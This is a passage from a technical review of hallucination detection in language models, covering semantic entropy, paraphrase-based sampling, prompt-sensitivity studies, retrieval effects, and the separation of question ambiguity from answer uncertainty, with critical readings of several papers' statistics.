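Length explains at least some of these drops. An answer of more than 100 tokens shares only a small part of its text with a short reference even if it is correct, so ROUGE-L marked such answers wrong either way. A detector that mostly responds to length will then seem to detect errors. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

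*The Illusion of Progress* reports drops of up to 45.9% in its abstract. That figure comes from perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and is the difference divided by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. The judge's agreement with human annotators was imperfect but much higher than ROUGE-L's (0.723 against 0.142), and the 200 answers compared were chosen to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The judge also labels refusals as hallucinations, which they aren't under the definition used here.

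A very simple detector, the average length of ten sampled answers, did nearly as well as semantic entropy, especially for Mistral. With example answers in the prompt, average length gave an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

This weakens the 2024 results less than the 2023 ones. *The Illusion of Progress* cites the *Nature* paper for the 0.3 threshold, but Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the sentence-length answers behind their 0.790 score. The different models and prompts in the newer tests could also explain the lower scores.

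### Errors that resampling can't reveal

Semantic entropy measures within-wording variance, since every sample answers the same prompt. It can detect a misreading if the model sometimes reads the question correctly. Under the clearest wording of the Aldmoor question, the model was right 90% of the time. If its wrong answers all match, the semantic entropy is 0.33. Under the vaguest wording, it gave the length of the bridge half the time and the correct number of years 45% of the time, and the entropy is 0.86. The higher score correctly indicates a problem, but it would be much the same if the model were guessing. A user who saw only the score wouldn't know whether to reword the question or look up the answer.

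If one wording always produces "640 metres" and another always produces "six years", the semantic entropy is 0 for each, because all ten answers to each wording match. Pooling five answers from each wording gives a semantic entropy of 0.693 and reveals the disagreement. Pooling doesn't help with a persistent error, because the score stays at 0 however many wordings one tries.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended by rephrasing the question. The current method measures consistency, so a low score is evidence of a correct answer only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right. Chakrabarti also found a weakness in long answers, where false claims get lower scores when they follow other false claims.

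### Sampling across paraphrases

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tried that extension. They treat sensitivity to wording as a generalization error: a model that had learned what a question means should give the same spread of answers however someone phrases it. If the spread changes, the model has learned something about particular strings of words instead. They therefore want the average over all $m$ wordings of a question,

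$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i)$$

where $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of answers to wording $t_i$ and $Q(c)$ is the distribution for the underlying question. This gives every wording equal weight, although users surely prefer some to others.

In practice, they generated a few paraphrases, sampled one or more answers to each and pooled them. They kept the total number of answers fixed, so that paraphrasing couldn't win merely by collecting more. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, averaged over five runs:

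| Total answers | Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.795 | 0.615 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.820 | 0.633 |

The higher AUROC shows that the score became better at ranking wrong answers above right ones. Cox and colleagues call this better "calibration", but that word usually means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which AUROC doesn't test. The improvement on TriviaQA is substantial, and most of it comes from adding one more wording. On Natural Questions, the improvement is only about two points, and the detector remains weak.

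They also compared paraphrasing with adding irrelevant tokens, changing the system's instructions and varying the temperature. Paraphrasing improved AUROC the most without lowering accuracy. Raising the temperature could also improve AUROC but made the answers less accurate.

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different groups, without measuring how similar they are. Cox and colleagues propose a measure that represents each answer as a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and computes the variance of the points. The law of total variance splits this variance into a part within each wording of the question and a part between wordings. With six answers on TriviaQA, the measure scored 0.790 using one wording and 0.849 using six.

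They used it to compare the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which had further training on human feedback. On TriviaQA, spreading twelve answers over six wordings raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that the further training made the model more sensitive to wording. The variances support this only modestly. With two wordings and six answers to each, the between-wording share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model, and by their estimate sampling noise alone would produce about 17%. With six wordings, the shares were 53.5% and 52.8%. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

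Sampling across paraphrases takes no more answers, but a person or model must write the paraphrases. Cox and colleagues don't give a figure for this extra work. If writing a paraphrase takes as much compute as sampling an answer, six paraphrases with one answer each take as much as twelve answers to a single wording, and on TriviaQA the two scored almost the same (0.803 and 0.801). A model can write several paraphrases in one reply, so the extra compute is probably lower. A paraphrase may also change the question. The model may then correctly give a different answer, which the score would count as disagreement.

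## Hallucination tests repeated under reworded prompts

Cox and colleagues reworded questions to catch more wrong answers. Rewording can also show whether a model gets the same questions right under different prompts, which an ordinary hallucination test misses. A model that scores 35% under each of two prompts may have answered the same questions correctly both times, or it may have lost some and gained as many others. Two teams investigated this by repeating standard tests under many prompts. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, used multiple-choice questions, while Kim and colleagues had models write short answers. Both teams sort errors by whether they recur when the prompt changes, but their sorting rules differ so much that the same set of answers can get opposite labels.

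### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Earlier researchers had paraphrased the prompts of hallucination benchmarks and reported only that accuracy barely changed. Ganesh and colleagues instead tracked each question separately. They ran eight benchmarks on 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The newest were from the Llama 3 family, and some, such as GPT-J and OPT, were several years older. They took the option with the best probability score as the model's answer. This involves no random sampling, so all the variation came from changing the prompt.

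Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two prompts produce different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\, \mathbb{1}\left[G(p_i(x_k)) \neq G(p_j(x_k))\right]$$

Here $G(p_i(x_k))$ is the model's choice for question $x_k$ under prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two choices differ. A question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt produces a different choice.

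A question's self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice. Ganesh and colleagues call a question "prompt-agnostic" if this probability is at least 0.8, and count it as factuality or an error depending on whether the answer is correct. They call everything below 0.8 "randomness", even if the benchmark's usual prompt produces the right answer.

Here are the results for Llama2-13B-Chat on the three benchmarks they discuss most:

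| Benchmark | What changed | Prompts | Accuracy (%) | Ambiguity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six worked examples | 50 | 32.97 ± 1.03 | 21.79 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (continuing a Wikipedia passage) | Wording of the passage | 10 | 50.32 ± 1.06 | 47.09 |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 34.84 ± 0.42 | 60.54 |

On Med-HALT, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, yet it changed its answer to most questions at least once. (The paper's main text gives the deviation as 0.23, but its table lists that figure for Llama3-8B-Instruct.) Although Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, 34.55%, its ambiguity was only 31.03%.

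Accuracy can stay steady across reworded prompts because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 4,000 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions and has an independent 30% chance of getting each of the others right whenever the prompt changes. Its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points across prompts. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be about 1.1 points. A small deviation may therefore reflect the size of the benchmark more than the stability of the model.

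One Med-HALT question describes a woman in her 28th week of pregnancy who has a fever and joint pain and is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and its Instruct version gave the same wrong answer under the usual prompt. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, but the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking twice might therefore reveal a problem with Llama3-8B's answers but not with the Instruct version's.

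Some correct answers are just as sensitive to rewording. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues reported that 15% to 20% of answers were consistently correct, compared with accuracies of 25% to 30%.

### One dissent in twenty

Ambiguity depends heavily on the number of prompts tried. If each prompt independently has a 10% chance of producing an answer other than the model's usual one, the chance of getting at least one such answer is about 65% with ten prompts, 88% with twenty and 99.5% with fifty. Ganesh and colleagues used ten, twenty or fifty prompts depending on the benchmark, so their ambiguity figures aren't comparable across benchmarks.

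If all the questions in a benchmark were equally unstable, Med-HALT's ambiguity of 60.54% over twenty prompts would imply a 4.5% chance of deviation per prompt, and Wiki-FACTOR's lower ambiguity of 47.09% over ten prompts would imply 6.2%. Real questions aren't equally unstable, but Med-HALT could look less stable simply because it had twice as many prompts.

Adding prompts doesn't automatically raise or lower self-consistency, and a small amount of disagreement among the answers can still pass the threshold. If nine prompts out of ten produce one answer and the tenth produces another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, which passes.

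Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased the text of only one benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR, where software reworded a passage that the model had to continue, not a question. According to the main text, they shuffled the answer options in three other benchmarks and changed the order or selection of worked examples in four more. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the new versions kept the original meaning.

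Shuffling the options can also create ambiguity that has little to do with knowledge. A model that always picks the first option would change its answer to nearly every question, and its accuracy would stay near chance. Chance is 20% with Med-HALT's five options, and many of the older models scored only about 28%, so a preference for certain positions could explain a good part of their ambiguity.

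Results on two true-or-false benchmarks show that ambiguity can be hard to interpret without accuracy. On TrueFalse, six models each changed their answer to every statement at least once, and their accuracies ranged from 49% to 52%. On FEVER, Bloom-7.1B changed only 0.61% of its answers, but its accuracy was 50%, presumably because it gave the same verdict on almost every claim.

An abstract of an earlier version, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, states that more than half of the responses on benchmarks such as Med-HALT change between correct and incorrect. The 2026 definition of ambiguity does not support a claim that strong, because it also counts a switch from one wrong option to another.

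Most errors on TruthfulQA were prompt-agnostic, while Med-HALT had far more randomness. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the TruthfulQA result to the benchmark's purpose, which is to collect misconceptions that models could have learned from the web. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks, not Claudette Colvin, as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat. The explanation is plausible, but the TruthfulQA test was also milder, because it reordered worked examples, which may disturb a model less than reordering the options it must choose from.

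Their examples also include errors that are weak evidence of what the model knows. One persistent Med-HALT error came from a question that refers to a photograph of a rash, which the dataset doesn't supply. Many of the unstable Med-HALT answers were numbers, which are easier to guess than to infer, such as how many hours without dilation count as an arrest of labour.

### Detectors follow consistency

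Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four simple hallucination detectors respond to errors or to inconsistency. Two used the probabilities of the answer options, a third compared the model's hidden states for the question with and without the chosen answer, and the last used the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the chosen answer was correct.

For each model, they averaged a detector's scores over the model's right answers and over its wrong ones. This gave up to 16 pairs of averages per benchmark, and they used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences tended to have the same sign. They repeated the test with prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers in place of right and wrong ones.

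Four detectors and three benchmarks gave twelve tests comparing consistent with inconsistent answers and twelve comparing right with wrong answers. The difference had a p-value below 0.05 in eleven of the consistency tests and six of the correctness tests. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors detect consistency, not correctness.

That claim is too strong. If the detectors had no connection with correctness, fewer than one test in twelve would fall below 0.05 by chance. On Wiki-FACTOR, asking the model about its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.001) more clearly than consistent answers from inconsistent ones (p = 0.058). The p-values also show only how reliably the averages differ across 16 models, many of them closely related, and not how well a detector separates individual answers.

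When the team lowers the self-consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the p-value for the relationship between perplexity and correctness on Med-HALT rises from below 0.001 to 0.072. This is odd because whether an answer is correct shouldn't depend on that threshold.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide more direct evidence, using questions without answer options. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all the samples had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then measured how well detectors separated these errors, and the errors that varied, from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and two question sets:

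| Detector | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own verdict | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy does worse on repeated errors almost by definition, because samples that all agree score about zero. A repeated error can even score lower than a correct answer, since the model varies some of its correct answers. The drop for the other detectors is more informative. A probe doesn't need the samples to disagree, yet it was also worse at recognizing repeated errors.

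Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden state and combined the two scores. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

They also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, up to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much less common with size, but repeated errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Larger models may still have corrected some repeated errors, because they may also have added new ones by giving the same wrong answer each time where a smaller model's wrong answers varied.

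All of these samples came from the same wording of the prompt. Rewording it could still change some of the repeated answers, so they are only candidates for persistent errors.

### Retrieval as a source of variance

Giving a model relevant documents should help with errors it would otherwise repeat, but which documents are retrieved also depends on the question's wording. Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER with ten paraphrases of each item, using BM25, a word-matching search method, to find Wikipedia passages. Retrieval moved many questions into the consistently correct group. Among the remaining errors, more moved from prompt-agnostic to random than the reverse.

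One Wiki-FACTOR item concerns a bar owner called Tarracino. Without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct usually chose the continuation in which he retired in 1992. With retrieval, only some paraphrases brought up a document giving the correct year, 1989. The model chose the 1989 continuation on those, and its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Ganesh and colleagues rightly count this as added inconsistency, but the model also went from nearly always wrong to sometimes correct.

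They then measured how often at least one paraphrase retrieved a different document. On Wiki-FACTOR, this happened for 69% to 75% of the "random" questions, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 29% of the consistently correct ones. On FEVER, the ranges were 88% to 95% and 80% to 92%, and for two models the rate was higher for the consistently correct questions. The link between retrieval changes and "random" questions is therefore clear on Wiki-FACTOR but weak on FEVER. It doesn't prove that retrieval caused the answers to change, because a vague passage, or a paraphrase that altered the passage's meaning, could have changed both the documents and the answer.

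*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, separates the two effects by holding the documents fixed. Llama-3.1-8B answered paraphrases of each question in its own words, with no random sampling. In one condition each paraphrase retrieved its own five documents, and in the other every paraphrase got those retrieved for the original question. A judge model then compared the answers. The last column gives the share of the disagreement that disappeared when the documents were fixed:

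| Question set | Document overlap (%) | Agreement, own documents (%) | Agreement, fixed documents (%) | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 25% |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 42% |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 | 32% |

Overlap here is the number of documents that two paraphrases both retrieve, divided by the number of distinct documents they retrieve in total. Two lists of five documents have an overlap of 43% if they share three and 25% if they share two. Typical paraphrases of a TriviaQA question therefore shared only two or three of their five documents.

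Retrieval accounted for between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, and the rest remained when the model saw identical documents. On ELI5 and Natural Questions, where answers run to several sentences, two answers can disagree without either being wrong, because each may emphasize different true points.

### Thirty paraphrases, without answer options

Ganesh and colleagues left free-form answers for later work because judging them would require a model that adds its own errors. Kim and colleagues studied short answers in October 2026, after auditing how other researchers use the word "hallucination".

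Researchers collected 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% included any factual error, and most of the rest defined it as unfaithfulness to a source. The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

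By the audit's count, 15% of the papers concluded that fixing errors required outside knowledge or retraining, or that other methods fixed them only in part. Most of those papers, 11% of the total, hadn't checked whether a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting would correct the errors. Both percentages cover only papers that had passed two earlier filters for their definition of hallucination and their treatment of uncertainty. The audit classes 41 of all 91 papers as having tested some kind of reformulation.

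For the experiments, Kim and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without any supporting documents. They combined three kinds of change:

- 30 paraphrases that a language model wrote, which the researchers checked for meaning and hints;
- three instructions that ask only for a short answer, with a fourth in some tests that adds "If uncertain, say: I don't know";
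- five decoding settings, one of them greedy.

With three instructions, this gives 450 combinations per question. The answers were not multiple-choice, but the team still constrained them by requesting a "best guess" and a confidence score in JSON in its prompt template.

Kim and colleagues label only the questions that the model gets wrong under the original prompt. They call an error a semantic illusion if at least one condition corrects it. If no condition corrects it, they call it a confabulation, unless the model expresses uncertainty at least once, in which case they put the question in a separate group.

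With ten paraphrases and the answer-only instructions, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% involved expressed uncertainty. Adding the fourth instruction moved nearly all of the confabulations into the uncertain group, leaving 4% as confabulations. A single "I don't know" among the wrong answers is enough to move a question, so this shift doesn't mean that the models usually abstained on those questions.

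The labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases, when their agreement with the labels from all 30 had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Labels also changed less than the text of the answers. With more random decoding, Llama's exact wording matched only 34% of the time across conditions, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. Ten paraphrases with greedy decoding are therefore a reasonable substitute for the full grid and take much less computation for anyone repeating the test, although the labels' stability doesn't show that they measure what their names suggest.

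### What one right answer proves

Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently. They use "knowledge" loosely, and say that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a fact. They treat a fact as accessible if some equivalent prompt produces it.

The difficulty is that guesses are sometimes right. Suppose a model has no idea who designed a bridge and has a 5% chance of naming the right person on each independent try. The chance of at least one correct answer is

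$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

over ten tries, and about 79% over thirty. Most such guesses would end up in the class that is supposed to show stored knowledge. The prompt's request for a best guess makes this more likely. With 450 combinations, even a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once 99% of the time if the tries were independent. They aren't, because a model often repeats its guess when only the instruction or the temperature changes, so the real figure would be lower.

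The team tested another possible explanation, that some paraphrases give the answer away. For each paraphrase, they compared the probability of the correct answer with its probability under the original question. The differences centred on zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases don't seem to have hinted at the answer in general.

This check doesn't rule out luck. A paraphrase that doesn't make the correct answer more probable can still produce it through a random draw, or through a small shift in probabilities that puts it ahead of a nearly tied answer. Kim and colleagues report no chance baseline.

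Some of the team's figures are evidence against the explanation that the correct answers were just lucky guesses with a 5% success rate. Among semantic illusions, the median share of correct answers over the 30 paraphrases was 17% for Gemma (about five answers) and 13% for Llama (about four). On questions where a model guessing at that rate succeeded at least once, it would typically get two answers right. The share of confabulations that turned into semantic illusions also levelled off between 18% and 24% as the team added paraphrases. If the answers to all of those questions had been independent guesses with a 5% success rate, the share would have kept rising towards 79%.

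A success rate of 13% to 17% is about what a model would get by guessing at random among six to eight plausible answers. A model could form such a shortlist by knowing, for instance, the decade in which something happened, without knowing the date. The semantic illusions probably include both questions whose answer the model knows but seldom produces and questions where it guesses from a shortlist.

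Comparing how often a model gives the correct answer and each wrong one would help to separate these cases. Suppose a bridge opened in 1911 and a model says 1911 under four wordings out of thirty. If it also says 1908 four times and 1913 nine times, it gives the correct year no more often than some wrong ones. The four correct answers would be better evidence that the model has stored something about the date if no other year appeared more than once.

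Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because testing more paraphrases can only lower it. That holds for their behavioural definition. But each lucky guess keeps a question the model can't really answer out of the count, so the true share of missing knowledge could be higher than the confabulation rate.

### Fourteen methods, sorted by error

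The labels could be useful even if they don't reveal what a model knows. Kim and colleagues used them to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, each of which saw only the original question. Here are the average results for methods that rely on uncertainty, in percent. "Corrected" means the share of detected errors that a method turned into correct answers:

| Measure | Instructions used for labelling | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
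|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Answer only | 34.2 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Missed | "I don't know" added | 50.4 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Corrected | Answer only | 3.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Corrected | "I don't know" added | 2.2 | 30.4 | 0.4 |

The gap in correction between semantic illusions and confabulations is large. Across the wider set of methods, only those that use external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. Even these methods corrected semantic illusions more often, so supplying documents or facts doesn't guarantee that they include the missing fact.

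One might object that the definitions produce this gap, since methods that add no facts should have trouble correcting an error that appeared under every prompt. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap appears even for methods that don't use paraphrasing. This rules out one kind of circularity, but the labels still sort questions by whether the model ever answers correctly. Anything that disturbs generation gives the model another chance to answer a semantic illusion correctly. Rewording the question alone produces a correct answer 13% to 17% of the time for the median semantic illusion, so that range is a better baseline than zero for judging a correction rate of about 30%.

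The evidence on detection is much weaker. With answer-only instructions, uncertainty-based methods missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. With the fourth instruction included, they missed half of the confabulations, but confabulations made up only 4% of the errors. The results also varied widely between methods (standard deviation 33.5 points).

Kim and colleagues also conclude that existing detectors mostly flag expressed uncertainty, which the researchers don't consider hallucination. Uncertainty-based detectors did give questions with the uncertainty label the highest average score, 0.57 when the fourth instruction was included, against 0.42 for each of the other two groups. However, the label applies to the question, not to the answer given to the detector.

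Most of these questions had produced confabulations until the researchers added the "I don't know" instruction. By the team's definition, the model must therefore have given a confident wrong answer to the original prompt. A detector that flags that answer is correct, whatever the model says under a different instruction. This problem is smaller with the answer-only instructions, but only 2% of the errors then fall into the uncertain group.

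The team also found that detectors based on hidden states caught confabulations better than those based on uncertainty in the text, which is consistent with the results for the probes that Tan and colleagues tested. But the comparison included only four methods that used hidden states and two that used uncertainty in the text, and one method was in both groups.

### Same answers, different labels

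The two schemes overlap less than their descriptions suggest. Suppose someone asks a question in ten wordings, the original wording gets a wrong answer, and the model never expresses uncertainty:

| Answers to ten wordings | Ganesh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different wrong answers | Randomness | Confabulation | Unstable error |
| The same wrong answer ten times | Prompt-agnostic error | Confabulation | Persistent error |
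| The same wrong answer nine times, correct once | Prompt-agnostic error | Semantic illusion | Unstable error |
| The same wrong answer five times, correct five times | Randomness | Semantic illusion | Unstable error |

If a model gives a different wrong answer to each of ten wordings of a question, its self-consistency is as low as possible. Ganesh and colleagues would call this randomness, while Kim and colleagues would still count it as confabulation. Ganesh and colleagues couldn't have observed this case because their questions offered only a few options, but it is easy to produce with free-form answers about dates or names.

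The labels also suggest different remedies. Ganesh and colleagues recommend measuring the model's uncertainty to address randomness, while Kim and colleagues recommend external knowledge or retraining to address confabulation. Both suggestions make sense when a model gives ten different wrong answers, because the disagreement between answers can be a warning to the user and a document can supply the fact.

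Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define hallucination as instability under paraphrase, so a model that repeats a falsehood under every wording isn't hallucinating by their definition. Their "semantic stability" score is the average share of paraphrases that produce a model's most common answer under greedy decoding. They tested only one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its score rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after they removed 32% of its parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model. They work at SparseTech, which has a patent pending on related technology.

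The improvement didn't carry over to factual questions. In a separate test with 50 prompts and ten paraphrases of each, stability on facts fell from 44.0% to 23.2%, while on school arithmetic it rose only from 29.6% to 31.6%. Flouro and Chadwick say that the original model gave its arithmetic answers in different formats, so some of the measured instability may have come from formatting.

Flouro and Chadwick asked both models for the largest planet in ten wordings. The original model named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and gave its most common answer only twice. The pruned model replied six times that "the largest planet is the sun". Under their definition, the pruned model hallucinates less on this question, but they acknowledge that it had become more stable and wrong, and they recommend always reporting accuracy alongside stability.

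## Questions and instructions that the model misreads

Sorting errors by whether they recur assumes that the model is answering the question the user had in mind. This assumption can fail when the question has several reasonable readings, when the model misreads a clear question, or when the model accepts a false premise in the question.

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two fair readings. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, point out that the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If the user meant the 1967 film and the model says "Johansson", the answer is a misreading in the sense used here, but it's hard to blame the model unless it knew about both films and could have asked which one the user meant. (The vaguer wordings of the Aldmoor Bridge question were ambiguous in the same way.)

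Suppose the user asks who voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and the model replies that Johansson voiced it in the 2016 film. The reply is true, but the question was clear, so the misreading is entirely the model's error.

The question "Why did Australia move its capital from Sydney to Canberra?" contains a false premise, because Sydney was never the national capital. Parliament met in Melbourne before it moved to Canberra. A model that gives reasons for the move from Sydney has understood the question but endorsed a falsehood, which is a hallucination. If the model instead explains the move from Melbourne without pointing out the false premise, it has answered a different question, which is a misreading. Both are model errors, even though the user introduced the false premise.

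### Turning "unlikely" into a number

Models can misread instructions as well as questions. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for the probability that the event each one described would happen, on a scale where the prompt defined 0 as definitely not, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely. One version of the prompt called for a single whole number, and the other for a number and a reason of three or four sentences, in JSON. Each model received each prompt ten times per expression, at its provider's default temperature. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Llama 3 8B.

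On average, the models' numbers were close to a benchmark from 20 studies of people. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word, and their answers cluster near 0 and near 50.

Asking for a reason often made a model's numbers more consistent. For "very unlikely", the variance fell in every model whose numbers had varied substantially when no reason was requested. But for "impossible", the variance rose sharply in GPT-5.4-nano. Its explanations show that it interpreted the same instruction in incompatible ways. It sometimes gave a probability near zero, sometimes gave 50%, citing the lack of context, and at least once reversed the scale and gave 90%.

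A few misreadings can account for a lot of variance. In an invented example where eight answers out of ten are 0, one is 50 and one is 90, the standard deviation is about 29 points, even though the model may have interpreted "impossible" the same way every time. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes misread the task entirely. When asked about "almost certain", it once estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing, and answered 1.

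Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, also varied more on "possible" when they had to give a reason. This is less clearly an error, because the word has more than one fair reading. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the explanations brought out this ambiguity, but they didn't formally test whether the models' answers form two clusters, as people's do. They also didn't paraphrase the instruction, so all the variance they report is among answers to the same wording. A clearer instruction might have prevented some of the misreadings.

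The effect of explaining is also uncertain because the second prompt both asked for a reason and changed the output format. It listed the "number" field before the "reason" field. If a model wrote them in that order, the reason could only justify a number already chosen. Any benefit would then have to come from the format, the model's hidden reasoning or the request for a reason.

In another test, the models turned a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano missed by 26.8, slightly worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50.

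### Uncertainty about the question and about the answer

When answers vary, the model may be unsure what the question means or unsure of the answer. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate the two. A model writes several clarified versions of a question, each one is answered several times, and software groups the answers by meaning. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

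$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[H(Y \mid X, C)\right]$$

$X$ is the question, $C$ is a clarification and $Y$ is the answer. The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. The mutual information, $I$, measures how much the answers differ between readings, and the last term is the average entropy within a reading. The formula resembles the law of total variance, with clarifications in place of wordings, but a clarification, unlike a paraphrase, is meant to narrow the question's meaning.

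Suppose a model gives the two *Jungle Book* films equal weight. Once the user specifies the film, the model names the right actor 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, with a different wrong name for each film. Compare this with asking who designed the Aldmoor Bridge, which has only one reading. The model gives two names 45% of the time each and two others 5% of the time each, and clarifying the question makes no difference. The entropies, in nats, are:

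| Question | Total | Between readings | Within readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who voiced the snake? | 1.018 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Who designed the bridge? | 1.018 | 0 | 1.018 |

Semantic entropy would be 1.018 for both sets of pooled answers, but the split shows that the user should specify the film in one case and look up the answer in the other.

The method only works if the clarifications cover the relevant readings. If the model that writes them covers only one film in its clarifications, the between-readings part is zero. It can also be zero when a model misreads every clarified version in the same way. A high value doesn't show that the answers are correct, because the model could make up a different actor for each film.

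In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions, some of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. The between-readings part detected the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. It reached 0.898 with the annotators' clarifications, but this is best treated as a ceiling because the same annotations determined which questions counted as ambiguous. On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, where the ambiguity was easier to spot, the method scored 0.813 and semantic entropy scored 0.660.

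*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical databases. The question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to patients' current age or their age at diagnosis, and the two readings produce different database queries. A system should ask the user which one they mean. If its answers still vary after the reading is fixed, a person should review them.

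Their entropy uses degrees of similarity between answers, so the simple formula above doesn't hold. Subtracting the entropy of the readings from the total gave a negative number in 53% of cases on one question set. Instead, they use a matrix operation, the Schur complement, to remove the part of the similarity between answers that the readings explain, and then compute the entropy of what remains.

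They also tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on general questions with two or three human-written readings each. Among cases with above-median total entropy, accuracy was 56.6% when answers were fairly stable within each reading and 21.1% when they weren't. Judged by total entropy alone, both groups would have counted as uncertain. The accuracy gap was about 60 percentage points for Kimi K2 but 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so separating the groups is much more useful for some models than for others.

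### AmbigQA and its successors

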